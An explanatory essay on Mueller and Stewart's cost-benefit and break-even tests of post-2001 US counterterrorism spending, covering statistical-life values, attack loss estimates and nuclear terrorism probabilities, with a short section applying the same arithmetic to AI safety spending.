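# Cost-benefit tests of counterterrorism spending and their application to AI safety

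## What does it mean to ask whether safety spending is proportionate?

A proportionality test compares the money and time a safety measure takes with the harm people can expect it to prevent. The measure passes if preventing that harm is worth more than the money and time. Governments make such comparisons, called cost-benefit analysis, for road barriers, air pollution limits and nuclear power plants. In most of these cases, engineers and economists can work from long records of accidents or illness.

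The test is harder to apply to two newer cases, terrorism and artificial intelligence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and several other countries spent heavily to stop terrorism, which kills few people in the West in most years but killed thousands in 2001. More recently, researchers, company heads and governments have argued over how much to spend, and how much progress to give up, to guard against harm from AI, including AI systems that could kill everyone. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart worked out a simple form of the test for terrorism. The same arithmetic applies to AI almost unchanged, but the inputs are much harder to estimate.

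### The question and the people who put it

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) asked whether the gains in security after 2001 were worth the money. They called the usual question, "are we safer?", the wrong one because the answer is always yes. Even one guard at the door of one building makes the country very slightly safer. The risk analyst Howard Kunreuther had made much the same point shortly after the 2001 attacks, when he asked how much a country should pay to make an already tiny probability a little smaller.

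Asking only whether a measure improves safety sets no limit on spending, because any measure that does some good passes. A test of whether the improvement is worth its cost can rule measures out. The growth in US homeland security spending mostly failed that test when Mueller and Stewart applied it. The test also includes opportunity cost, meaning what people give up when they put money, time or a technology's benefits into safety. Mueller and Stewart point to seat belts, smoke alarms and vaccination as places where the same money would have saved more lives.

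Mueller taught at the University of Rochester and then at Ohio State University, where he has been professor emeritus since 2021. He is also a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The books listed in Mueller (2026), *Vita and Bibliography of John Mueller*, indicate his leanings. *Overblown* (2006) argues that politicians and a "terrorism industry" inflate threats, *Atomic Obsession* (2010) is about nuclear alarmism, and the subtitle of a 2021 book includes the phrase "the case for complacency". Stewart worked in risk assessment for infrastructure, which led him to advise on terrorism, according to *Dist. Professor Mark Stewart*, a profile by the Australian academy of engineering and technology (ATSE). He was at the University of Newcastle in Australia when the two wrote their main studies, and he moved to the University of Technology Sydney in 2022,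 according to the profile *Distinguished Professor Mark Stewart*.

One of the two had argued for years that Americans exaggerate their dangers before he did the calculations. That is a good reason to check the inputs carefully, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

### The formula

The benefit of a safety measure is a product of three things:

Benefit = baseline probability × loss × share of risk removed

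The measure passes if this benefit exceeds its cost over the same period, usually a year.

The baseline probability, or baseline risk, is the yearly probability of the harm without the measure being tested. If the harm can happen several times a year, the expected number of events replaces the probability, so a bombing that would happen twice a year counts as 2. The loss is the size of the harm in money. Mueller and Stewart count deaths, property damage and indirect costs such as lost business, along with psychological and political effects. The expected loss is the baseline probability multiplied by the loss, so a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Risk reduction is the share of the baseline risk that the measure removes, either by making the harm less likely or by making it less severe.

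In a magazine version of their argument, Mueller and Stewart explain the formula with a dangerous bend in a road, where a warning sign lowers the chance of a crash and a crash barrier lowers the damage. Some invented figures show how the terms interact. Say the bend has a 10 percent chance each year of a crash that costs $5 million, so the expected loss is $500,000 a year. A sign that cuts the expected loss by 20 percent is worth $100,000 a year and costs almost nothing, so the road agency should put it up. A barrier that cuts the expected loss by 60 percent costs $270,000 a year. Without the sign, the barrier is worth $300,000 a year, which is more than it costs. Once the sign is up, the expected loss is $400,000 a year, and the barrier is worth only $240,000, which is less than it costs.

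The same barrier is measured against a different baseline in each case. The test therefore has to start from a world with existing precautions in place, and late additions to a safety program tend to look worse than early ones. Mueller and Stewart rely on this when they note that people usually adopt the cheap and effective measures first.

The US Department of Homeland Security did not always multiply likelihood, vulnerability and consequences to estimate risk. According to a Congressional Research Service analysis that Mueller and Stewart cite, the department often scored a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack together on an 80-point scale, scored the likelihood of an attack on a 20-point scale, and added the two. A vulnerable and important building could therefore earn protection even if it had no chance of being attacked, whereas multiplying would have given it a risk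 of zero.

The department also tended to rank risks against each other without estimating how large any of them was. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack. As Mueller and Stewart point out, it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, but one would want to know how likely a tsunami is before paying for a sea wall.

Expected loss can sometimes be estimated from a market price. Mueller and Stewart report that by 2009 the median premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. Dividing the premium by the property's value gives a yearly probability of less than 1 in 30,000 that terrorists would destroy it. They treat this as a cautious estimate, presumably because a premium also has to cover the insurer's overheads and profit. But the premium may leave out part of the cost of a very large attack, because insurers returned to this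 market only after the federal government agreed to help them with terrorism losses.

The formula also treats a certain loss of $1 million and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion as equal. Many people don't see them as equal, and much of the argument over both terrorism and AI depends on whether they should.

### Putting a value on lives

Much of the loss in a deadly event consists of deaths, so the formula needs a money value for them. US agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total people will pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. The Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard example. Suppose 100,000 people could each reduce their chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. This would prevent one death on average. If the average person would pay $100 for the reduction, the group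 would pay $10 million, which is the VSL.

Nobody in the example has put a price on a life. EPA has proposed replacing the term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) with "value of mortality risk reduction" because the usual term suggests a choice between your money and your life. Estimates of the VSL are based on small risks, using the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, what buyers spend on car safety options or smoke detectors, and answers to surveys. EPA's rules typically change a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 at most. The VSL describes choices about risks of that size and is a poor guide to what the same people would pay to escape a 1-in-10 chance of dying.

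There is no single federal figure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, cited academic estimates from $1 million to $10 million and left the choice to the agencies. The current figures are higher than that range:

| Agency | VSL | Basis |
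|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | analyses with a 2025 base year |
| Department of Health and Human Services | $14.1 million (low $6.6 million, high $21.5 million) | risks changing in 2026, in 2025 dollars |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $7.4 million | 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of the analysis |

The transportation figure comes from DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, explains how the health department calculates its figure. The department started with the midpoint from a literature review, $9.0 million in 2013 dollars, then adjusted for inflation and earnings, which added about 55 percent. The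 more than threefold gap between the low and high estimates comes from the underlying studies.

Economists often value a prevented death at a round $10 million. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, says the federal government generally uses this figure, though these two departments now use much higher values. For rough estimates, this difference matters less than the uncertainty in the probability, which could be off by a factor of ten. Moving from $10 million to $14 million raises the value of each prevented death by only 40 percent.

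People seem to dread deaths from terrorism more than deaths on the road, which raises the question of whether to assign them a higher value. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) mentions a study for the Department of Homeland Security that proposed counting such deaths at twice the usual $6 million to $7 million. Mueller and Stewart kept the usual value and added the economic and psychological side-effects of an attack separately, case by case.

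Agencies can also decline to put a money value on lives. In January 2026, EPA published an economic analysis of a rule on combustion turbines that gave no money value to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. The agency said that earlier estimates had made the science look more certain than it was. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply that EPA had published uncertainty ranges for decades, and that the new analysis gave only six lines to the uncertainty in its cost estimates. Hubbell has a stake in this because he formerly led the EPA group that produced such benefit estimates, but the objection holds regardless. If the costs have numbers and the benefits don't, a reader comparing them will treat the benefits as zero. If a regulator took the same approach to AI, where the uncertainty is far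 greater, no safety measure would pass a cost-benefit test.

### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, and it can happen without anyone lying. After the 2001 attacks, US intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were at large in the country. By 2005, Mueller and Stewart recount, the FBI and other agencies had failed to find any true sleeper cell. Political incentives also encourage threat inflation. In a passage Mueller and Stewart cite, the journalist James Fallows observed that a politician who backs more security can never be proven wrong, since a quiet year can be taken as evidence that the measures worked and an attack as evidence that the country needs more of them.

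The argument for using a cost-benefit test as a check on this is that it makes officials commit to numbers that others can dispute. When Mueller and Stewart searched the Department of Homeland Security's publications, they found the likelihood of an attack described in words such as "imminent" and "persistent", and only one numerical estimate of how much any measure reduced risk. Nobody can show that a word like "persistent" overstates the likelihood by a factor of fifty. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), Mueller and Stewart accept that ordinary people will let emotion crowd out analysis, but they hold officials to a stricter standard.

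The cost-benefit test is only a partial check. Someone can inflate the probability to get a larger dollar benefit, or enter one that is too low to spare an industry the expense. The test makes either distortion easier to see if there is independent evidence to compare the probability with.

### Applying the test to AI

An AI safety measure is any spending, rule, test or delay meant to reduce harm from AI systems. The four main kinds enter the formula in different ways.

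- Research funding pays for work on how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and on how to notice when they don't. The costs are mostly salaries and computing. Any risk reduction comes later, and only if developers use the results.
- Testing of models means probing a system for dangerous abilities or behavior, such as a willingness to help someone make a pathogen. A test removes no risk on its own. The reduction comes from what the developer does next, which may be to fix the system, restrict it or hold it back.
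- Legal duties on developers oblige companies to do things like assess risks, report accidents or protect their systems from theft. Companies bear the cost of complying, and the benefit depends on whether anyone enforces the duty and whether the duty goes beyond what careful companies already do.
- Slowing development means delaying the training or release of more powerful systems. This may need little direct spending. Its main cost is an opportunity cost, because whatever good those systems would do arrives later.

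Some proposals belong to more than one kind. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist whose work Gilson describes, suggests taxing the specialized chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research. If the tax were large enough, it would also slow development. Jones reasons much as Mueller and Stewart do. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one death is worth $100,000.

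The source of the 1 percent is a separate question. Terrorism has a historical record. According to US State Department data covering several decades, international terrorism killed 482 people a year worldwide, and Mueller and Stewart calculate from historical data that an American's chance of being killed by a terrorist is about 1 in 3.5 million a year. People can dispute whether the future will resemble that record, but Mueller and Stewart say that those who expect something far worse need to demonstrate why.

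The worst harms that people fear from AI have never happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency or cost from past cases. Decades of terrorist attacks that mostly killed few people are evidence about terrorists, who had every chance to do worse in that time. But nobody has yet built the machines that people fear, so the absence of an AI catastrophe is very little evidence that they would be safe, and the lack of data doesn't make a disaster likely either.

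Risk reduction is hard to estimate in both cases. Mueller and Stewart had no measurement of how much the new security spending had reduced the risk of terrorism, so they assumed a figure that they considered generous. They could at least compare the result with what terrorists had attempted. By 2014, they had counted 54 cases since the 2001 attacks in which Islamist terrorists had planned or carried out violence inside the United States, and could ask how much damage those plots would plausibly have done. Jones has no such list for AI catastrophes. "We don't quite know what the risk is," he told Gilson, and he ran his calculation 10 million times with different values for the risk and the other unknowns.

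## How did Mueller and Stewart test counterterrorism spending, and what did they find?

Nobody knows how many attacks terrorists would have carried out in the United States after 2001 if governments had spent no more on security than before. The benefit formula needs that number, because the baseline probability is one of its three terms. Writing in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2014, Mueller and Stewart got around the gap by rearranging the formula:

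Attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart used break-even analysis, which works backward from a measure's cost to the amount of harm it must prevent to be worth it. They express that harm as a number of attacks, so readers can judge whether terrorists would otherwise have carried out that many.

### The cost of the new security

Before the 2001 attacks, American governments spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism, in 2010 dollars. Within a decade they were spending about $75 billion a year more. Federal departments accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence agencies for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion. The intelligence figure is the least certain, because Mueller and Stewart had to estimate how much of an $80 billion intelligence budget went to new work on threats at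 home. They tested only the increase and treated the earlier spending as given.

The $75 billion is a low figure, which makes it easier for the spending to pass the test. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, listed more than $200 billion a year in costs that they had left out. Private firms spent $10 billion on extra security, and property owners paid nearly $4 billion in terrorism insurance premiums. Security rules cost the economy at least $30 billion in lost output. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost $150 billion in 2009 alone. Slower and more expensive air travel also leads some short-haul passengers to drive, which is far more dangerous than flying. They estimated that this causes 500 extra road deaths a year, which they valued at $3.2 billion.

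In their paper for the Cato Institute, Mueller and Stewart argue that fear of terrorism drove almost all of the growth in spending after 2001, though some of the money may pay for other things, such as patrolling the border. Even if only half of the increase went to counterterrorism, the number of attacks needed to justify the spending would fall by half, which makes little difference to their conclusion.

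### The cost of an attack

Most terrorist attacks kill nobody and do little damage, so Mueller and Stewart started their scale well above the typical attack, with the 2009 shootings at the Fort Hood army base in Texas. The gunman killed 13 people. At roughly $7.5 million a life, the deaths come to $98 million. The shootings did little wider harm to the economy, so Mueller and Stewart set the total loss at $100 million.

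Mueller and Stewart estimate that the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing cost $500 million. That is far more than the three deaths alone would account for, because the bombing also injured hundreds and police spent nearly four days hunting the bombers. Visitors cancelled trips, and shops inside the crime scene closed. Boston's economy produces close to $1 billion a day, so a drop of 5 or 10 percent over several days adds up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

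The 2004 Madrid train bombings killed 191 people, and the 2005 London bombings killed 52. Most estimates of the losses are $2 billion or $3 billion, but Mueller and Stewart used the top of the range, $5 billion. For the attacks of 11 September 2001 they used $200 billion, which includes $20 billion for the lives lost, $30 billion for physical damage, and $70 billion to $140 billion for lost economic output. These parts add up to between $120 billion and $190 billion, so $200 billion is on the high side, as they admit. They used $1 trillion and $5 trillion for nuclear explosions in American cities.

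Mueller and Stewart left the wars out of both the costs of counterterrorism and the losses from terrorism. They see such wars as a choice that the attacked country makes, although counting the war in Iraq as a result of the 2001 attacks would make those attacks many times more expensive. They argue that the cheapest counterterrorism measure is to refrain from overreacting.

### The share of risk removed

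The share of risk that security removes is the input with the least evidence behind it, and nobody measured it. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the security in place before 2001, together with the public's alertness afterward, removes 45 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removes another 50 percent, for a total of 95 percent.

Mueller and Stewart had reasons for crediting so much to the older measures. Without help from the new programs, passengers and crew overpowered a man who tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in 2001, and passengers did the same to a man with a bomb in his underwear in 2009. Michael Sheehan, a former deputy commissioner for counterterrorism in New York City, wrote that the most important successes since 2001 came from capacities the country already had.

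Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, studied security measures at shopping centers. The cheapest measure they looked at, getting people to report suspicious packages, cut the risk by 60 percent. Searching bags at the entrances was costly and annoying, and it cut the risk by only 15 percent. If homeland security works the same way, $75 billion of later measures probably didn't remove half of the risk. But the study covers only shopping centers, so it can't show how much the extra intelligence work achieved.

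### The break-even table

Take an attack on the scale of the Boston bombing:

$75 billion ÷ ($500 million × 0.5) = 300 attacks a year

The new spending would break even only if terrorists would carry out at least 300 Boston-size attacks a year, or nearly one a day, in a country with no security at all. At 300 attacks, the older measures and the alert public would stop 45 percent, or 135. The new spending would stop half, or 150, which would have cost $75 billion, the same as the new security. The remaining 15 attacks would succeed.

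The same calculation for other losses and other shares of risk gives the number of attacks a year that terrorists would have to carry out in the absence of all security:

| Share of risk the new spending removes | Fort Hood ($100 million) | Boston ($500 million) | London ($5 billion) | 11 September 2001 ($200 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7,500 | 1,500 | 150 | 3.75 |
| 25 percent | 3,000 | 600 | 60 | 1.5 |
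| 50 percent | 1,500 | 300 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 75 percent | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 90 percent | 833 | 167 | 17 | 0.42 |
| 100 percent | 750 | 150 | 15 | 0.38 |

To justify its cost, the new spending must stop a number of attacks equal to that cost divided by the loss per attack, whatever share of the risk it removes. That is 150 Boston-size attacks a year, 15 London-size attacks a year, or three attacks like those of 2001 every eight years. The guess about risk reduction only affects how many attacks would have to be attempted for the spending to stop that many.

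The 15 attacks that succeed allow a check that Mueller and Stewart don't make. If the threat was large enough to justify the spending and security removed 95 percent of it, 15 Boston-size attacks a year should still have succeeded, or 180 over twelve years. Among the Islamist attacks that Mueller and Stewart counted in the twelve years after 2001, only the Boston attack itself was that large. Anyone who justifies the spending by attacks of this size has to believe that security stopped well over 99 percent of them.

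For attacks like those of 2001, the same check is much weaker. The spending pays for itself if terrorists would carry out 0.75 such attacks a year without any security. If security removes 95 percent of that risk, one attack would succeed about every 27 years, and events since 2001 do not rule this out. The decades before 2001 are better evidence because the country had only the older measures then. A threat that large should have produced an attack on this scale at least every two or three years, but only one occurred in all that time.

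So a defender of the spending has to argue that the danger rose sharply in 2001. Many people thought so at the time. Rudy Giuliani, the mayor of New York in 2001, later said that any security expert would have predicted "dozens and dozens" of similar attacks over the following years. Mueller and Stewart regard the 2001 attacks as an aberration, and the years since have fitted their view much better than the prediction Giuliani described.

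### The 1,667 car bombs

The best-known result of the 2011 study is a different number. In May 2010 a man tried and failed to set off a car bomb in Times Square in New York. Mueller and Stewart valued a successful attack of that kind at $100 million. They also split the risk reduction the other way, with 50 percent for the older measures and 45 percent for the new spending:

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

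In the summary of the 2011 study, Mueller and Stewart said that the new spending would have to stop all 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. This overstates their result, because 1,667 is the number of attacks that would happen each year without any security. The new spending has to stop 45 percent of them, which is 750 a year or about two a day. Mueller and Stewart gave the correct requirement in the Cato paper.

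Their loss estimate for the Times Square bomb also rose. The 2014 journal article grouped it with Boston at $500 million. In *Chasing Ghosts*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) added possible losses to business and tourism and gave $1 billion as an upper limit.

| Version | Loss from a Times Square bomb | Share of risk the new spending removes | Attacks a year without any security | Attacks a year the new spending must stop |
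|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 study | $100 million | 45 percent | 1,667 | 750 |
| 2014 article | $500 million | 50 percent | 300 | 150 |
| 2016 book | $1 billion | 50 percent | 150 | 75 |

The break-even number of attacks fell by a factor of eleven in five years, almost entirely because Mueller and Stewart raised their estimate of what one car bomb in Manhattan would cost. That is a good reason not to quote 1,667 as a finding about terrorism. The conclusion doesn't change, though, since 75 car bombs a year is still more than one a week.

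### The plots that came to light

Mueller and Stewart compared these thresholds with the 54 Islamist cases they had collected. Over twelve years the terrorists in these cases killed 19 Americans, 16 of them with guns and three with homemade bombs. Some plotters planned small attacks, such as leaving a grenade in a trash bin at a mall. Others talked about toppling skyscrapers or bringing down the Brooklyn Bridge but seem to have had no means of doing so.

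By the time of *Chasing Ghosts*, the list had grown to 62 cases involving around 100 people. If all 62 would have been as costly as the Boston bombing, and the new spending stopped every one, the benefit would be $31 billion, enough to pay for about five months of the increase.

Mueller and Stewart doubt that the public hears about only some of the plots, though officials often hinted at successes they couldn't reveal. Police agencies have been eager to publicize the plots they break up, and when Dana Priest, a *Washington Post* reporter, asked officials for any foiled plot she could print, even in general terms, she received nothing. Officials may still have sincerely believed in a hidden threat. Each day they read the Threat Matrix, a spreadsheet of thousands of raw leads, and George Tenet, who ran the CIA, wrote that believing even half of it could drive you crazy.

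The 54 cases may also leave out some terrorists who were charged with other crimes. By one FBI estimate, only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges, and the rest end in simpler charges, such as immigration offenses. Multiplying the 54 cases by four gives 216, or 18 a year, compared with the 150 Boston-size attacks a year that the new spending must stop. Some of the people convicted on lesser charges were released after short sentences, and none of them later appeared in the 54 cases.

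Deterrence is harder to account for, because security may have persuaded some people never to start plotting, and there is no way to count them. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone put off by guards and cameras was not very dedicated. They also point out that there were few plots in the months right after the 2001 attacks, before the new measures were working.

The point about dedication doesn't help Mueller and Stewart, because the formula should count an attack as prevented even if the man who abandoned it was half-hearted. The timing of the plots is better evidence, although the public was unusually watchful in those months. Mueller and Stewart also report that Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States does, and that Britain probably faces a greater threat. If American spending were deterring hundreds of attacks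 a year, one would expect many more attacks in those countries.

Terrorists can also switch targets. People who wanted to attack the American military at home have mostly gone after recruiting offices in cities, where security is far lighter than on bases. Mueller and Stewart use this to argue against deterrence, since a determined attacker can always find another target. A barrier outside one building may cut that building's risk by 80 percent but barely reduce the country's risk if the attacker chooses another building nearby. Adding up the risk reductions for separate buildings in the formula will therefore overestimate the benefit.

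The last objection is that the police catch only incompetent terrorists, while clever ones wait. Mueller and Stewart ask why the clever ones had still done nothing more than a decade later. *Chasing Ghosts* reviews the careers of supposed masterminds and finds that they mostly failed. Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, used a bomb far too small to topple a tower, and police found one of his collaborators because he kept trying to recover the $400 deposit on the van used in the bombing. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 2001 attacks, confessed to many other schemes, nearly all of which failed or never got started.

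But Mohammed, who failed so often, also caused the $200 billion loss. Mueller and Stewart are right that a long list of failures shows most plots come to nothing, though it is much weaker evidence about how bad the worst plot will be.

### Lives saved, and how much risk is acceptable

Stewart and Mueller's earlier study, *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, used 2007 budgets and counted only deaths. It divided the rise in federal spending, $32.1 billion a year after inflation, by the number of lives that increase might have saved. Between 1970 and 2001, terrorists killed 3,338 people in the United States, an average of 104 a year, and nearly all of them died in the 2001 attacks or the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

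| Estimate | What the new spending achieves | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Halves the average death toll | 52 | $617.3 million |
| Conservative | Ends terrorist killings altogether | 104 | $308.7 million |
| Upper bound | Stops one attack like those of 2001 in six years | 500 | $64.2 million |

Regulators at the time were usually willing to spend between $1 million and $10 million to save a life. Even the most favorable estimate of the cost per life saved is more than six times the top of that range.

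The upper bound is less damning than it looks because it counts only deaths, which made up about a tenth of the $200 billion loss in 2001. If the new spending stops one such attack every six years, it prevents losses of about $33 billion a year, slightly more than the $32.1 billion it costs. Stewart and Mueller defend counting only deaths by citing a RAND report by the economist Benjamin Zycher. He estimated that the economic losses avoided are worth about as much as the lives saved, and that raising money through taxes doubles its true cost, so the two corrections cancel out. That may be fair for ordinary attacks, but it badly undercounts the damage of 2001. Even with all the losses counted, the spending would still fail at the upper bound if its cost were doubled. The more serious problem with the upper bound is that there is little or no evidence that the spending stopped an attack of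 that size.

The argument that the money could save more lives elsewhere is hard to rebut. Mueller and Stewart cite estimates that smoke alarms save a life for about $200,000. By those estimates, putting a working alarm in every home would save 890 lives a year for $178 million, about half a percent of the increase in security spending. They also cite an exercise in which the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg asked experts how best to spend an extra $75 billion on the world's problems. The experts estimated that $2 billion for child vaccination and nutrition programs could save 1.5 million lives. They found that measures against international terrorism cost 3 to 25 times what they were worth, but they valued a life at only $2 million, which lowers the estimated benefit of any measure that saves lives in rich countries.

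Another way to judge a danger is to compare it with an acceptable-risk limit, a yearly probability of death or disaster below which a regulator requires no further reduction. A review of 132 federal decisions about chemicals that cause cancer found that regulators never acted when a person's yearly risk of dying was below 1 in 700,000. They generally treat risks above 1 in 10,000, and sometimes above 1 in 100,000, as unacceptable. An American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack is 1 in 3.5 million, well inside the range that regulators leave alone.

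That figure depends on the years one chooses. The 104 deaths a year before the new spending, in a population of 300 million, give an annual risk of 1 in 2.9 million. Mueller and Stewart calculate a risk of 1 in 4 million for 1970 to 2013, and 1 in 110 million for 2002 to 2013, when terrorists killed 33 people in the United States. Leaving out the deaths of 2001 would make the 1970 to 2013 risk almost nine times smaller. Even the highest of these risks is well below the 1 in 700,000 limit.

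The risk was already below the limit before 2001, the period that most of the record covers, so the spending since then can't be the only reason the risk is low. Mueller and Stewart add that deaths would have to rise 35-fold, to more than 3,000 a year, to bring the risk up to 1 in 100,000. That would take an attack like those of 2001 every year.

In one case, the government called a comparable risk acceptable. Some airport body scanners used X-rays, and John Pistole, the official in charge, said their small risk of causing cancer was well within safety standards. Mueller and Stewart put this risk at 1 in 60 million per scan. They estimate the chance that terrorists kill a passenger on any one flight at 1 in 90 million, although their own counts (363 deaths among 29 billion passengers) give about 1 in 80 million. By either figure, the risk the scanners were meant to reduce was smaller than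 the cancer risk Pistole accepted.

Mueller and Stewart are less convincing when they use past attacks to predict future ones. In 2014 they wrote that there had been no major terrorist attack in the West since 2005, but Anders Breivik had killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. In 2016 a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, nearly four times the toll at Fort Hood. Attacks like these leave the total far below the break-even numbers, but they show that a decade with few attacks is a poor predictor of the next one.

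### What officials did instead

In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported on its nearly two-year study of how the Department of Homeland Security analyzed risk. The committee called the department's methods for floods and hurricanes "near state of the art", but it found none for terrorism that were good enough to support the department's decisions. This confirms that officials hadn't done the calculation, but it doesn't show that they spent too much, since spending can be worth its cost even if nobody has checked.

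Mueller and Stewart blame the missing analysis on probability neglect, which means judging a danger by how bad it would be while ignoring how likely it is. They accuse officials of four errors.

- **Focusing on the worst case.** Officials talked about a nuclear bomb in Manhattan while they spent most of the money on defenses against much smaller attacks. Anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is likely should spend on tracking nuclear material, because guards at office buildings won't stop one. The security writer Bruce Schneier adds that worst-case thinking can support either side of any argument. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without the plant the country might run out of electricity.
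- **Adding probabilities when they should multiply them.** Because the department added its score for likelihood to its score for consequences, it could leave a less important building unprotected even if an attack on it was certain.
- **Ranking risks without measuring them.** A ranking shows officials how to divide up a budget among cities or buildings. It gives them no way to find out that the whole budget is too large.
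- **Inflating the enemy and the targets.** A 2009 department plan described terrorists as "relentless" and "patient" in a discussion two paragraphs long. Marc Sageman, a former intelligence officer who studied both public and secret records, estimated that al-Qaeda's core had fewer than 150 people. Officials also labeled a great many places "critical infrastructure", and nearly half of federal homeland security spending went to protecting them.

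Sometimes the department refused to do a cost-benefit analysis even when asked. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wanted a full analysis of a plan to scan every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that this would be useful but said it would place "significant burdens on agency resources". Mueller and Stewart think it would have taken a few analysts a year at most.

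### Which measures pass

The spending increase as a whole failed Mueller and Stewart's test, but they also tested several measures separately. Stronger cockpit doors and training crews to resist hijackers both appear to be worth the money. They are cheap, and they block the method of attack that did so much damage in 2001.

Air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers, clearly fail the test. Mueller and Stewart say that marshals reduce risk by almost nothing compared with the alternatives. This is presumably partly because hijackers can no longer get through the cockpit door and passengers now fight back, so there is little risk left for a marshal to remove. In the same way, the warning sign left little risk for the crash barrier to remove.

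Mueller and Stewart judge the value of full-body scanners "questionable at best", a milder verdict than they give air marshals. The scanners cost $1.2 billion a year and help only against bombs and weapons that passengers carry on their bodies. The Government Accountability Office had said that a cost-benefit analysis of the scanners was important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that the department had done one before it began installing them.

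Protecting an ordinary office building is almost never worth the cost. Mueller and Stewart calculate that a serious attack on the building would have to be a thousand times more likely than it is now for the protection to be worthwhile. They reach a similar result for bridges.

The FBI does much better. It spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, which is a twenty-fifth of $75 billion, so every number in the break-even table shrinks by a factor of 25. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the bureau removes 90 percent of the risk by itself. On that assumption its budget pays off if terrorists would otherwise carry out between six and seven Boston-size attacks a year, or about the same number of London-size attacks in a decade. It also pays off if the bureau's work is aimed at one attack like those of 2001 every 60 years:

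$3 billion ÷ ($200 billion × 0.9) = 1 attack every 60 years

The 90 percent figure is very generous, since Mueller and Stewart's main test credited all of the new spending together with only 50 percent. If the FBI also removes 50 percent of the risk, there would have to be such an attack about every 33 years for its spending to be justified. Still, agents who follow up leads can work against any kind of plot, and an attacker can't avoid them by picking a different building. Air marshals and body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's whole counterterrorism program, and Mueller and Stewart would rather spend that money on the FBI.

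Mueller and Stewart leave open whether the FBI's budget is justified. Some people will find one attack on the scale of 2001 every 60 years plausible. Others will expect such attacks to be much rarer because, as Mueller and Stewart point out, the 2001 attacks killed seven times as many people as any other terrorist attack in history. If the right figure is one every 600 years, the FBI's work against them is worth $300 million a year, a tenth of what it costs.

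## Does the test hold for attacks that are rare, very large or especially feared?

Mueller and Stewart's break-even table has two more columns, for a nuclear explosion at a major port ($1 trillion) and for one at Grand Central Station in New York ($5 trillion). The spending is much easier to defend there. If the new security removes half of the risk, it pays for itself when terrorists facing no security at all would set off a port bomb about once every 7 years:

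$75 billion ÷ ($1 trillion × 0.5) = 0.15 attacks a year

For a nuclear bomb at Grand Central, the spending breaks even at 0.03 attacks a year, or one every 33 years. For Boston-size attacks, the same spending breaks even at 300 a year. Hardly anyone expects a bombing nearly every day, but many serious people have expected a nuclear attack every few decades. Mueller and Stewart think one is very unlikely, so their verdict on the largest attacks depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

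### How likely is a nuclear attack?

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher who had advised the White House on science policy, tried to calculate it. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, broke the attack into a few stages and gave each one a number:

- Two terrorist groups in the world are able and willing to try. Each has a 30 percent chance a year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or the material for one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year.
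- An attempt can be a raid by outsiders, a theft by insiders, a black-market purchase or a deal with a government. Across the four routes, about 20 percent of attempts succeed.
- A group that has the material has a 40 percent chance of making a working bomb, and then a 70 percent chance of delivering it and setting it off.

Multiplying 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 gives a 5.6 percent chance that an attempt ends in an explosion. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an explosion somewhere in the world is 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over a decade. Bunn put the loss from an explosion at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is about $136 billion a year.

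Bunn presents these as one plausible set of numbers and invites readers to substitute their own. Some of them look high. He counted three to six known attempts in fifteen years, which would mean a 10 to 20 percent chance per group per year, but he used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. Terrorists do not appear to have been behind any of the confirmed successful thefts of nuclear material.

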